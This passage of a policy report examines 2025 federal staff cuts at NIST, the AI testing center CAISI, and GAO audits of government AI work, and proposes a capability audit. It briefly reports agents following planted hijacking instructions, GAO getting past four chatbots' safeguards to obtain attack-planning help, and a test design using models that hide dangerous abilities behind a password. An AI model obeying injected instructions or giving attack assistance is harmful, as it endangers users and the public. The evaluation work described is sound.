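The administration also told agencies that winter to identify probationary employees they did not want to keep and to prepare reductions in force, the formal procedure for federal layoffs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists both directives. In February, Trump ordered agencies to plan on hiring no more than one person for every four who left.

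News of planned firings at NIST came out on February 19. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that up to about 500 probationary employees were at risk and that some had already received verbal notice, but that officials had not made a final decision on how many to dismiss. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted", and a day later Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for".

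On Monday, March 3, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 percent of the 500 in the February reports. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices, which manage federal subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff. The reason for the smaller number is not public. Managers may have won exceptions, or some of the 500 may have already left.

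### The court orders

On March 13, a federal judge in Maryland temporarily blocked the dismissal of probationary employees at 18 agencies, including the Commerce Department. Four days later, the department's acting general counsel wrote to the dismissed employees that the department was reinstating them and placing them on administrative leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025).

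The reinstatement lasted less than a month. On April 8, the Supreme Court set aside a similar order in another case, and the next day an appeals court sided with the administration in the Maryland case. Both courts ruled that the groups or states that sued lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Neither court decided whether the firings were lawful (Michigan Public, *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers*, 2025).

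The Commerce Department then fired staff at NOAA, its weather and ocean agency, again on April 10. It backdated the dismissals to the original firing date, and some employees told Boulder Reporting Lab (2025) that they had never received their full benefits during the brief return. The 73 NIST employees probably went through the same sequence, since the same department lawyer wrote both letters, but the reporting on the second round is about NOAA.

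A court eventually found the mass firings of probationary workers illegal. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the court did not require agencies to take back many of those they had fired. Some federal employees won reinstatement but stayed on leave until as late as December 2025, a long wait for anyone who could earn more at a technology company.

### How NIST lost more than 700 people

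Most of NIST's staff losses had little to do with the firings. Zhang, a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, used OPM's workforce data to separate some of the ways people left. The second-to-last row of the table shows the departures that remain after subtracting those known to have happened in one of these ways.

| How people left NIST in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Dismissed while on probation, March 3 | 73 |
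| Deferred resignation | about 80 |
| Reduction in force | 0 |
| Other routes, including retirements, buyouts, ordinary resignations and expired appointments | about 550 |
| Total | more than 700 |

The figure for other routes is approximate because OPM's data may not yet have included everyone who accepted deferred resignation, and it is unclear how OPM counted people whom the department fired, reinstated and fired again. Even if the count of dismissals is off by a few dozen, they would still be a small part of the total.

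NIST encouraged some of the other departures by offering early retirement and cash payments after the January email. These offers appeal most to people with long careers, and they contributed to the loss of the Computer Security Division's leadership. The division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them within months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, was among those who left, and his deputy became acting chief.

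The Information Technology Laboratory, which includes that division, lost about 89 employees in a year, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 by early 2026. Its director, Kevin Stine, gave the staff counts to an advisory board, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

According to OPM's data, NIST's workforce shrank by 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the whole federal civilian workforce. If NIST started with the roughly 3,400 employees that Fortune reported, about 2,800 remained at the end of the year. Both numbers may be slightly low. More than 700 departures, with very few new hires to offset them, would be closer to 19 percent of 3,400, so NIST may have started with a few hundred more people.

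NIST's budget documents show a smaller decline because they count positions, some of which are vacant. The agency's main research account funded 2,675 positions in fiscal 2025 and 2,450 in fiscal 2026, a cut of about 8 percent. Yet NIST expected the work done in those positions to grow from 2,218 full-time equivalents to 2,281. It seems to have eliminated many vacant positions and planned to fill more of the rest. However, the 2026 number was a plan that NIST made while hiring was still tightly limited.

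The budget documents also suggest that NIST protected its AI work. Positions in the program that covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology fell by 3 percent, from 385 to 373, compared with 9 percent in basic measurement science and services and 8 percent in communications and cybersecurity. Stine said the smaller staff had forced his laboratory to concentrate on priorities, with "critical emerging technologies" near the top.

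This protection did not shield the center from the effects of cuts elsewhere. Across the science agencies, the largest staff losses were in administration and program management. A shortage of human resources and contracting staff at NIST, along with the hiring freeze, may help explain why NIST left AI money uncommitted in 2025.

### Why a new office is easier to cut

Probationary employees are the easiest federal workers to dismiss, and they make up a larger share of a new office's staff. Suppose an agency has an old laboratory with 100 employees, 8 of them on probation, and a new testing office with 30 employees, 18 of them on probation. If the agency dismisses everyone on probation, the laboratory loses 8 percent of its staff and the testing office loses 60 percent. The agency loses 26 of its 130 employees, or 20 percent, a figure that greatly understates the loss at the testing office.

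The testing office would lose even more of its technical skill. An agency that sets up an office often starts with experienced staff who know how to write agreements and manage budgets, then recruits specialists from outside. If 10 of the 12 longer-serving employees do policy and administration, and the other 2 test models along with 15 of the 18 newcomers, dismissing the newcomers would cut the number of testers from 17 to 2. If the office could then hire one person for every four it lost, it could recruit 4 testers, for a total of 6.

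In February 2025, many of the AI Safety Institute's employees were still on probation because it had begun recruiting about a year earlier. A plan to dismiss all probationary employees at NIST could have removed much of the institute's expertise. It would have cut about 15 percent of NIST's staff.

Government-wide figures fit this pattern. The share of federal workers with less than two years of experience fell from 16.2 percent to 10.3 percent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If the workforce shrank by 10 percent, the number of these newer workers fell by about 43 percent, and the number of longer-serving workers by only about 4 percent. Firings explain only part of the difference, because some newer workers passed the two-year mark and the hiring freeze kept agencies from replacing them.

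The numbers for particular fields are less certain. In 2024, the Department of Energy had 116 employees in the physical sciences with less than a year of service. For 2025, Zhang could find only 12, but OPM withheld the length of service of more than 200 others. The count also leaves out most scientists at the department's national laboratories, because they work for contractors.

A formal layoff, or reduction in force, would not have protected new specialists much better. Agencies rank employees partly by length of service, so recent hires are again among the first to lose their jobs. Cuts made through retirement offers do less harm to an office with a young staff, because few of its employees are old enough to accept. That may be one reason the center fared better in 2025 than NIST's cybersecurity staff did.

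### What the AI Safety Institute lost

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on February 5, 2025, two weeks before the reports of mass firings. In her year in the job, she had overseen the institute's first testing agreements. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. She later joined Anthropic.

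The number of others who left is harder to establish because OPM's data cover NIST but not an office as small as the institute. If Axios was right that the March dismissals included no technical staff, the institute's testers kept their jobs that day, although some of its other employees may have lost theirs. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, was still there in 2026. The words "gutted" and "done for" described the expected effects of the February plan, which officials did not carry out in that form.

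A threat of dismissal can still drive staff away, because employees who expect to be fired look for other work, and those with the most valuable skills find it fastest. Axios noted in March that technology staff who lost government jobs might not want to return, given the demand for them in industry. Nobody can count the people who decided not to apply to the institute that spring, but it could have hired few of them during the hiring freeze.

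The remaining staff continued to test models, under the name CAISI from June. In September 2025, OpenAI credited them with finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent. That month, the day before the government shutdown began, they also published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted to hijack them.

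The center could still do serious technical work after the cuts. It is less clear how much more it would have done with a permanent director and the freedom to hire throughout 2025, when its mission grew most.

### 18F, the US Digital Service, the AI Corps and CISA

Other civilian offices had technologists whom the government could have lent to the center or used for AI work elsewhere. None of these offices existed mainly to test frontier models, but together they employed many of the people who knew how to build and buy software inside the government.

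**18F** was a team of about 90 people in the General Services Administration that built software for other agencies and advised them on buying it. The administration closed it on March 1, 2025, and told the staff during the night that it considered their work noncritical. This was the most complete loss among the offices, because the government kept neither the team nor its in-house consulting role.

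**The US Digital Service** was a White House unit that sent experienced engineers to help agencies with failing or important systems. It had also helped agencies have technical experts, instead of personnel officers, judge applicants for technical jobs, a reform that would be useful to an office hiring AI testers. On January 20, 2025, Trump renamed it the U.S. DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. The new leaders dismissed about 40 people in February. The Associated Press reported that 21 of the roughly 65 staff whom the administration had brought into the new organization then resigned together. They objected to using their skills to weaken government systems.

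The Department of Homeland Security announced the **AI Corps** in February 2024, with a goal of hiring 50 AI specialists that year. It had about 30 by the end of the year. Nearly all of them had joined within the previous twelve months, so the Corps was as exposed to the cuts as the hypothetical testing office above. The published workforce data do not show how many stayed through 2025.

**CISA**, the department's cybersecurity agency, shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end, a loss of almost 30 percent. It fired about 130 probationary employees in February and had to reinstate them in March under the same Maryland order that covered Commerce. As at NIST, most of the employees it lost either accepted an offer to leave or resigned without one.

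CISA's losses are not visible in the Department of Homeland Security's total. The department's workforce shrank by only about 1 percent between December 2024 and January 2026, while the Department of Education's fell by more than 45 percent (GAO, 2026). Homeland Security was hiring large numbers of immigration officers at the time, but they cannot replace staff who find weaknesses in a power company's network.

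Across the federal government, more than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees left between January 20 and December 31, 2025. After limited hiring, the net loss was 17,228, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The departures stalled the replacement of a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed work on IRS computers.

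### The case for a smaller workforce

The administration argued that the federal bureaucracy was wasteful and insular, and that taxpayers and the economy would gain if more people worked in the private sector. A government can have too many employees doing work of little value, and ordinary civil service rules make it slow to reassign or dismiss them. An offer of paid resignation is gentler than a layoff because employees can refuse it.

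The cuts can also save money. If the 80 NIST employees who took deferred resignation each cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, paying them for seven months without work would cost $7 million. NIST would then save $12 million a year for as long as it left their posts empty. It would save less if it later had to replace them, because it would have paid people to leave and would then have to pay to recruit and train their successors.

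The results of NIST's encryption program give some support to the administration's position. Its staff check whether the encryption in products that agencies buy meets federal standards. The backlog fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026, partly because the program automated reviews that junior employees used to do by hand. But David Hawes, who manages the program, said his team had made this progress "in spite of the loss" of staff and would otherwise have a shorter queue. The 30 most recent reviews still took an average of 348 days.

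Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, made a more modest defense in January 2026 when Nextgov/FCW asked him whether letting so many technology workers go had been a mistake. He acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said that disruption was not necessarily bad and that the government had not seen major system failures across the board. That is a fair point about existing systems. It is less reassuring about model testing, where the likely result of losing staff is a danger that nobody notices, with no outage to reveal it.

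The weakest part of the case is how the administration chose whom to remove. Probationary status mainly reflects how recently someone started a job, so it is a poor way to identify poor performers. A general offer to resign is likely to attract people who are close to retirement or confident of finding another job, and the confident ones include many of the best engineers. Eos quotes Russell Vought, the White House budget director, as saying before he took office that he wanted federal workers to be "traumatically affected". Fear does make people leave, but managers can't control which ones.

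By December 2025, the administration was recruiting technologists again through the Tech Force. The program had hired 500 engineers by November 2026, equal to about 3 percent of the net loss. Some of the departures may have been sensible, because an agency might reasonably replace people who maintained old systems with people who understand AI. But the program mainly seeks early-career workers, and the number of newer workers had just fallen faster than that of any other group. The administration was also looking for people much like the specialists whom agencies had recruited in 2024 and dismissed in 2025.

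In February 2025, NIST expected to lose up to 500 recent hires. A year later, it asked Congress for 34 new positions at the center to test AI models. It had also advertised jobs there during the hiring freeze, which shows that officials could make exceptions for work they considered important.

### Congress and the 5 percent rule

Some members of Congress and outside critics objected that the administration had cut the workforce without involving Congress. *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, points out that Congress had never authorized the deferred resignation program. It reports more than 150,000 participants in fiscal 2025, while the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026) reports 136,822 for a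 slightly different period.

Congress's main response to the NIST cuts was the fiscal 2026 spending law, which passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ. The White House also supported it. According to MeriTalk, the bill required congressional approval before an agency could cut more than 5 percent of a program's staff or funding. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said the package would restrain the White House through "precise, legally binding spending requirements".

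Section 505, as Congress enacted it, requires an agency to notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 30 days before shifting funds in a way that reduces a program's money or personnel by 5 percent. The committees can object, call officials to a hearing or write a stricter law the next year, but the agency does not need their approval under section 505 if it has given proper notice.

Congress has put versions of section 505 into its commerce and science spending laws for many years, and the 2025 cuts happened anyway. In *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the report on its version of the bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee also complained that the Commerce Department had ignored a related requirement that year by failing to submit a substantive spending plan. In response, the committee reduced the department's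 freedom to transfer money. It also told agencies to give 90 days' written notice before a reduction in force, but only in the report, not in the bill.

For an office as small as the center, 5 percent is only $500,000 of a $10 million budget, or one and a half people out of 30. The same section requires notice before an agency adds more than $500,000 or 5 percent to a program, whichever is less. NIST would have to tell the committees and wait 30 days before moving $1 million from its other AI research to the center, even in an emergency.

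The rule's largest gap is voluntary departures. The rule applies when an agency moves money from one use to another, and it is doubtful that a resignation counts as such a move, even if the agency encouraged it and then left the post empty. Most of NIST's 2025 losses were voluntary, and NIST completed no reductions in force. If the same law had been in effect a year earlier, it might have required notice of the February plan without covering most of the 700 departures. The center's staff losses in 2026 raise the same problem.

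There is little evidence on whether agencies have obeyed the rule. NIST notified the appropriations committees on April 8, 2026 of a plan to reorganize its semiconductor offices, so it has used the procedure at least once. OPM's data through January 2026 showed no significant further decline at NIST, but Trump signed the law only on January 23, too late for those data to show whether NIST was complying.

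The center's newest name may have required notice, because section 505 lists renaming an office among the changes that can require it. NIST was using the name CAISSI within about two weeks of Trump's order of September 29, 2026. To give 30 days' notice, the Commerce Department would have had to write to the committees before the President signed the order. It may have done so, or its lawyers may have decided that the new name needed no notice because it moved no money.

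An agency that breaks a notice rule of this kind faces mostly political consequences. In 2014, GAO found that the Defense Department had violated a similar 30-day requirement when it transferred five detainees from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. Because the law made the money unavailable without notice, GAO concluded that the department had also broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money that Congress has not made available. The act carries criminal penalties, but no one was prosecuted.

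## What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined the civilian government's AI work several times since 2023. In one audit, it found important guidance more than two years overdue. In another, nine months later, it found that agencies had completed every task on its list. Neither audit covered the center, and GAO does not appear to have audited it since. Most of GAO's AI reports cover agencies' own use of AI, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the government can test a frontier model.

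### How GAO audits an agency

Most GAO audits begin with a request from Congress, but the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can also start one without a request. Two House Republicans, Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte, asked GAO to identify which laws already apply to AI and where they overlap or leave gaps, according to MeriTalk's *House GOP Leaders Seek GAO Review of AI Laws Nationwide*.

GAO's auditors usually start with a law, an executive order or official guidance and make a checklist of its requirements. If a law requires an official to issue guidance on four subjects by a certain date, they check whether the official issued it on time and covered all four. They also collect the agency's records and interview the people responsible. In *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), GAO counted a task as fully implemented only if the agency's evidence "fully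 satisfied the requirement".

GAO then sends the agency a draft for comment. The final report often contains recommendations, each addressed to the official who should act. GAO lists them online as open until it sees proof that the agency has carried them out, or until it gives up on them.

GAO cannot force an agency to follow its recommendations. The agency's head must tell Congress in writing, within 180 days, what the agency has done about a recommendation, but may reply that the agency disagrees with it. After that, it is up to Congress whether to hold a hearing, change the law or cut a budget.

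GAO has a legal right to see most agency records, but it cannot force officials to talk to its auditors. In *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), GAO noted that two White House offices, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the science office, had declined to meet with it. The science office sent written comments instead, and OMB did not respond to the draft.

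### Inventories and overdue guidance in 2023

In December 2023, GAO published *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, an audit of 23 major civilian agencies. GAO compared each agency's inventory of current and planned AI uses with the official instructions. It also checked whether agencies had met selected requirements from a 2020 law and earlier executive orders and guidance.

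Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses of AI for fiscal 2022, such as analyzing drone photographs and choosing specimens for planetary rovers to study. Only about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 inventories were complete, and the other 15 had missing or wrong information. Two inventories listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the duties that applied to them individually, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Several of the offices responsible for guiding the others had also fallen behind. OMB had not issued its guidance on buying and using AI, the Office of Science and Technology Policy had not told agencies which of them had to plan for regulating AI, and OPM had not created or updated an occupation for AI work. The Commerce Department, however, had produced its required plan for AI technical standards.

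GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By April 2026 it had closed four of them, the same number as in July 2025.

| What GAO recommended | Number | Implemented | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or correct an agency's AI inventory | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Bring each AI application into line with a 2020 executive order, or retire it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 | 3 |
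| Carry out government-wide duties of OMB, OPM and the science office | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 4 | 31 |

After more than two years, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, or 11 percent. This is slow progress, since agencies usually carry out about 70 percent or more of GAO's recommendations within four years. Some agencies may have acted on recommendations still listed as open, because most of GAO's notes on them date from 2024. The Commerce Department, for example, expected to correct its inventory by the end of September 2024, but GAO's latest note on it is from that July.

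Other agencies had acted without satisfying the auditors. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) submitted inventories that still had gaps, and the Department of Transportation had followed the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. One open recommendation is addressed to the U.S. Agency for International Development, which the administration dismantled in 2025.

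Most of these failures would make little difference to someone testing a frontier model, but OPM's lack of an AI occupation would matter. By May 2024, OPM had estimated how many AI positions the government had and forecast future numbers, but it had still not created or updated the occupation. Without it, NIST advertised the center's testing jobs in 2026 as information technology work.

### One duty from the law to GAO's verdict

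OMB's overdue guidance is a good example of how GAO turns a law into a verdict. The AI in Government Act became law on December 27, 2020. It gave OMB 270 days, until September 23, 2021, to send agencies a memorandum on AI. GAO's recommendation lists five things that the guidance should do:

- inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI
- deal with the choice of a responsible AI official at each agency
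- recommend ways to remove barriers to using AI
- identify best practices for addressing discriminatory effects
- provide a template for the plans that agencies must write in response

When GAO reported in December 2023, OMB's memorandum was more than two years late. The delay also held up other agencies, which could not write plans to follow the guidance until OMB issued it. OMB agreed with GAO's recommendation.

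OMB issued a memorandum on March 28, 2024, two and a half years after the deadline. In May, GAO found that the memorandum met most of the requirement but did not include the template, so the recommendation stayed open.

President Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025. According to GAO's 2025 report, the new memorandum, like the old one, calls on OMB to provide a template for agencies' plans, but it sets no due date for it. In April 2026, GAO still listed its original recommendation as open and had not changed its May 2024 note. OMB's next update to the guidance is due by April 3, 2027.

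GAO was right to insist on the template, since the law requires it. But the word "open" doesn't show that most of the work had been done, and perhaps all of it by then.

A recommendation can remain listed as implemented after the policy that satisfied it is revoked. GAO also told OMB to publish a schedule for its AI policies. OMB disagreed, saying Biden's October 2023 executive order already contained one, and in July 2024 GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation. Trump revoked the order six months later, but GAO still lists the recommendation as implemented.

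### Why agencies passed every test in 2024

GAO's next audit covered Biden's 2023 order. The auditors chose 13 tasks concerning management and hiring and found that agencies had completed all of them by June 2024. Much as before, GAO assessed documents, interviewed officials and sent a draft to the responsible offices. It received only technical comments.

The 13 tasks ranged from issuing guidance to setting up working groups, with deadlines through March 2024, according to FedScoop. Six agencies were responsible for them, and OPM had the most, with four.

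The two audits reached different results because they measured different things. The first used a law, orders and guidance from Trump's first term, while the second used a single recent order from Biden, who was then president. Biden's order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on AI, and OMB issued its memorandum on the 150th day, March 28, 2024. The memorandum was on time under the order but two and a half years late under the law. It could also satisfy the order without the template, which only the law required.

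The tasks were also easier to finish. One central office can usually set up a working group by calling its first meeting, but an inventory depends on many offices across a department, which have to update it every year.

An inventory with no mistakes is also very hard to produce. The 20 agencies in the first audit reported an average of about 60 uses each. If an agency had to enter ten facts about each use, and its staff got each fact right 99 percent of the time, its chance of getting all 600 right would be about 1 in 400. The 15 faulty inventories are therefore weaker evidence of bad management than they seem, although some errors were serious, such as leaving out whether a system was already in use.

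Political attention probably helped too. White House officials had written the 2023 order only months earlier and were publicly tracking its deadlines. The older duties came from a previous administration, and a president gets little credit for carrying those out.

The perfect score was accurate, but it soon mattered much less in practice because Trump revoked the order in January 2025, seven months after GAO's assessment.

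### On time but incomplete

GAO came closest to judging the quality of agencies' work in an audit of how well they had assessed the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. Biden's order gave the agencies in charge of each sector 90 days to send DHS an assessment. They submitted all 17 as required, 16 for whole sectors and one for part of a sector.

In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), GAO compared the 17 assessments with six activities that it considers the basis of a good risk assessment. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template* names most of them. An agency should:

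- document its method
- identify how the sector uses AI
- identify the potential risks, including how likely they are
- evaluate the level of each risk
- identify ways to reduce the risks
- match those measures to particular risks

None of the 17 assessments fully covered all six. All of them identified uses of AI, but most did not fully identify the risks. None properly measured the level of risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. Without that measurement, the agencies could not match their countermeasures to the risks.

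The missing step matters because it shows which risks to address first. Suppose a water utility faces a 10 percent chance each year of an attack on its billing system that would cost $1 million, and a 0.1 percent chance of an attack on its pumps that would cost $2 billion. The expected loss is $100,000 a year from the billing attack and $2 million a year from the pump attack. An assessment that only lists both risks gives the utility no reason to protect the pumps first, and one that ranks them by likelihood puts the billing system first.

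Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, among other things. GAO put much of the responsibility on DHS, whose instructions had not covered all six activities. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it did not fully address likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS update the template quickly so that agencies could use it for their next assessments, in January 2025, and DHS agreed.

The update had still not appeared by February 2026. DHS said a March 2025 executive order had led it to pause the underlying infrastructure policy during a broader review. It expected to finish by March 31, 2027, more than two years after GAO asked for the update. Trump had also revoked the order that required the yearly AI assessments, so it is unclear how many more of them agencies will write.

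This is the most useful of GAO's audits for judging state capacity, because the auditors read the assessments as well as checking when they were delivered. All 17 would have passed if GAO had checked only the deadline. The center could help with their main weakness, because tests of how well models can hack are one of the few ways to estimate whether a new model has made an attack more likely.

### Counting uses and duties in 2025

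GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compared the AI inventories of 11 selected agencies and found that their reported uses of AI nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6 percent of the total to about 25 percent.

These numbers measure activity, but a chatbot that thousands of employees use every day may count as one use, the same as a small experiment that nobody continues. Agencies told GAO that they struggled to comply with federal policies while keeping up with a fast-changing technology. More uses also mean more systems to check, and few agencies have staff who can check them.

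In September 2025, GAO counted the government-wide AI duties that were in force that July. It reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, and found 94 duties. GAO divided them as follows:

- 51 for federal agencies in general
- 15 for OMB
- 10 for the Commerce Department and an advisory committee it oversees
- 9 for the White House science office
- 5 for the National Science Foundation
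- 3 for the General Services Administration
- 1 for the Executive Office of the President as a whole

GAO listed these duties without checking whether agencies had fulfilled them, and made no recommendations. It included a duty to advise a council that no longer existed, since the order imposing that duty was still in effect. The list was also bound to go out of date quickly, and the duty to run a center of excellence for AI at the General Services Administration expired in December 2025.

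None of the ten duties for the Commerce Department mentions the center. Several belong to NIST, such as developing standards for trustworthy AI and updating a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. A 2022 law also requires NIST's director to support AI work by expanding the agency's capabilities, "including scientific staff and research infrastructure". NIST lost more than 700 employees in the year that GAO listed this duty. But the law sets no staffing number or deadline, and NIST planned to increase its AI staff in 2026, so an auditor would struggle to call even that loss a violation.

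One likely reason GAO has produced so little about the center is that its audits usually start with a legal duty, and the center has no law specific to it. GAO could still audit the center against the White House's AI Action Plan, the instructions in spending bills or the center's own list of tasks. But those sources are easier than a law for an administration to change or a lawyer to dispute.

### GAO's work in 2026

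In a 2026 GAO audit of how agencies buy AI, some officials said they had trouble getting technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. They also found the costs of AI hard to understand. This is direct evidence that some agencies lack the people to judge the AI they are offered, although GAO did not measure how many.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department, DHS, the General Services Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs collect and share lessons from past AI purchases, and all four agreed. Those lessons can help purchasing officers ask better questions, but the officers would still need someone who understood the answers. The center has agreed to help the General Services Administration, but it is too small to help the whole government.

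Some faults from 2023 also reappeared. In May 2026, GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its uses of AI as required. In a separate audit, a panel of experts GAO gathered identified ten privacy problems that organizations face when using AI. OMB's guidance fully addressed two of them and partly addressed the other eight, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. One gap concerned how agencies should evaluate and audit their AI systems.

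Two other 2026 GAO publications are closer to national security, but neither audits an agency. *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026) explains how attackers and defenders use AI, including systems that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In May, GAO published a framework for comparing American AI with that of other countries. *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness* (Edwards, 2026) lists its four parts as science and technology, human capital, governance and the economy. An analyst could use the framework to judge whether the country has enough AI specialists, but not whether any of them work for the government.

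In a test in the spring of 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO released the results on November 18. It withheld its methods and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The test is strong evidence that a determined person could defeat these safeguards at the time, but it gives little indication of how often an attempt would succeed.

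Kevin Walsh, who directs much of GAO's work on AI, acknowledged that the project departed from GAO's usual reviews of government functions, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO did not examine whether the center had tested the same safeguards or what the center had found. The project shows that GAO is willing to test something itself when documents would not be enough to answer the question.

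### Compliance and capability

Nearly all of GAO's audits of civilian AI work measure compliance (whether an agency has done what a law or order told it to do) rather than capability (whether it can do a job well). An agency can have either one without the other.

For example, OPM completed its four tasks under Biden's order, but the talent surge they supported hired about 250 people across the whole government in its first year. Granting permission to hire AI specialists faster counts as a finished task even if no manager uses it.

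If an executive order told the center to publish guidelines on testing models for hacking abilities within 90 days, an auditor would check whether it had published them on time. The center could pass by paying a contractor to write them, even if its whole Cyber team had resigned the month before. If the team instead published excellent guidelines two weeks late because it had spent that time testing a dangerous model, the center could fail.

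Poor compliance is also weak evidence that an agency lacks technical skill. NASA and the Commerce Department reported the most uses of AI in 2022, and GAO told both to correct their inventories. An agency that used no AI had no inventory to correct, but that doesn't mean it understood AI better than NASA did.

There is still a good case for checking compliance. It gives auditors an objective standard, which makes it harder for an agency to dismiss a bad result as opinion. Late guidance can also do real harm, as when agencies could not write their plans because OMB had not written its memorandum. And if an office can't keep a list of its own AI systems, Congress has some reason to doubt that it controls them. But a member of Congress can't learn from compliance checks whether the center would notice that a new model was dangerous.

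### An audit that would test the center

GAO has measured an agency's ability directly before. In 2016, it reported that investigators using fake companies had obtained a license for dangerous radioactive material in one of three attempts. The licensing rules looked sound on paper, but the test showed that people could get around them. An audit of the center could use a similar approach, with five parts.

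The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, few enough for auditors to review every one. For each, they could record when the center got access to the model, whether the safeguards were off, how many times the testers repeated each task, and whether the developer received the results before release. They could also check whether other testers later found a serious problem that the center had missed. The review would be fairly cheap because most of the information should already be in the center's files.

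An outside laboratory could train a model that anyone can download to hide a dangerous ability unless the user enters a password. The center's testers would then try to bring out the ability without the password. The laboratory could prepare 20 versions with different hidden abilities or weaknesses, and some unaltered versions to check for false alarms.

If the testers found 14 of the 20, their success rate would be 70 percent, but with so few versions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. A hundred versions would narrow that range to about 60 to 79 percent, but would take far more work. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the results would be most useful for comparing the center with another team or with its own performance a year later.

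GAO could give the center a new model without warning and ask for an assessment in ten days. The auditors would record how long the center took to produce its first useful result, which experts it lacked and what other work stopped. The test would show how the center copes when a company offers access shortly before a release.

The UK AI Security Institute, or a Department of Energy laboratory if the material was classified, could repeat some of the center's tests without seeing its results. If the two teams' results differed, the auditors could find out whether the cause was a difference in computing time or software, or a mistake in reading the records.

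A technically excellent team can still fail to warn anyone, so GAO could interview current and former testers in confidence about whether anyone had asked them to soften or withhold a result. It could also compare drafts with final reports to see what changed.

The audit would mainly burden the center itself. Two large hacking tests at $200,000 each would use almost 60 percent of its likely computing budget for the year and occupy staff who would otherwise be testing real models. Unless Congress provided extra money, the audit would reduce the center's ability to test models, which is what it was meant to measure.

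GAO has its own scientists and engineers, but it would probably have to hire outside experts to prepare the altered models and judge the results. It would also have to keep some findings secret. If GAO published that the center was bad at detecting one kind of biological risk, attackers would learn which weakness to exploit. GAO could instead publish a summary and give Congress the details in a classified annex.

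Several people could request such an audit. Obernolte chairs the House subcommittee that oversees NIST's research and has already requested other AI work from GAO. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who requested the chatbot test, expects to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, MeriTalk reported. Some of the pending bills on the center also contain audit clauses.

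The companies could limit what GAO learned about their dealings with the center. GAO's right to see records applies mainly to federal agencies and organizations that receive federal money, and the center's testing agreements are voluntary. If a developer had refused or delayed the center's access to a model, the auditors could read the center's emails about it, but they might need the developer to agree to explain why.

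## The center in 2026: model tests, lost directors and White House control

No auditor has examined the center, so the best public evidence of what its staff of about 30 can do comes from 2026. That year, the staff tested models from leading American developers and published results on several Chinese ones. The center also lost two directors within three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing and planned to take over three of its senior staff.

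### More than 40 evaluations

When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, it said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is about two a month if the count began with the first testing agreements in August 2024, or nearly four a month if it began when Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025. Either rate is high for an office this small. But an evaluation can be a short check of one ability or several weeks of work on a new model, and NIST did not say how many of each it had counted.

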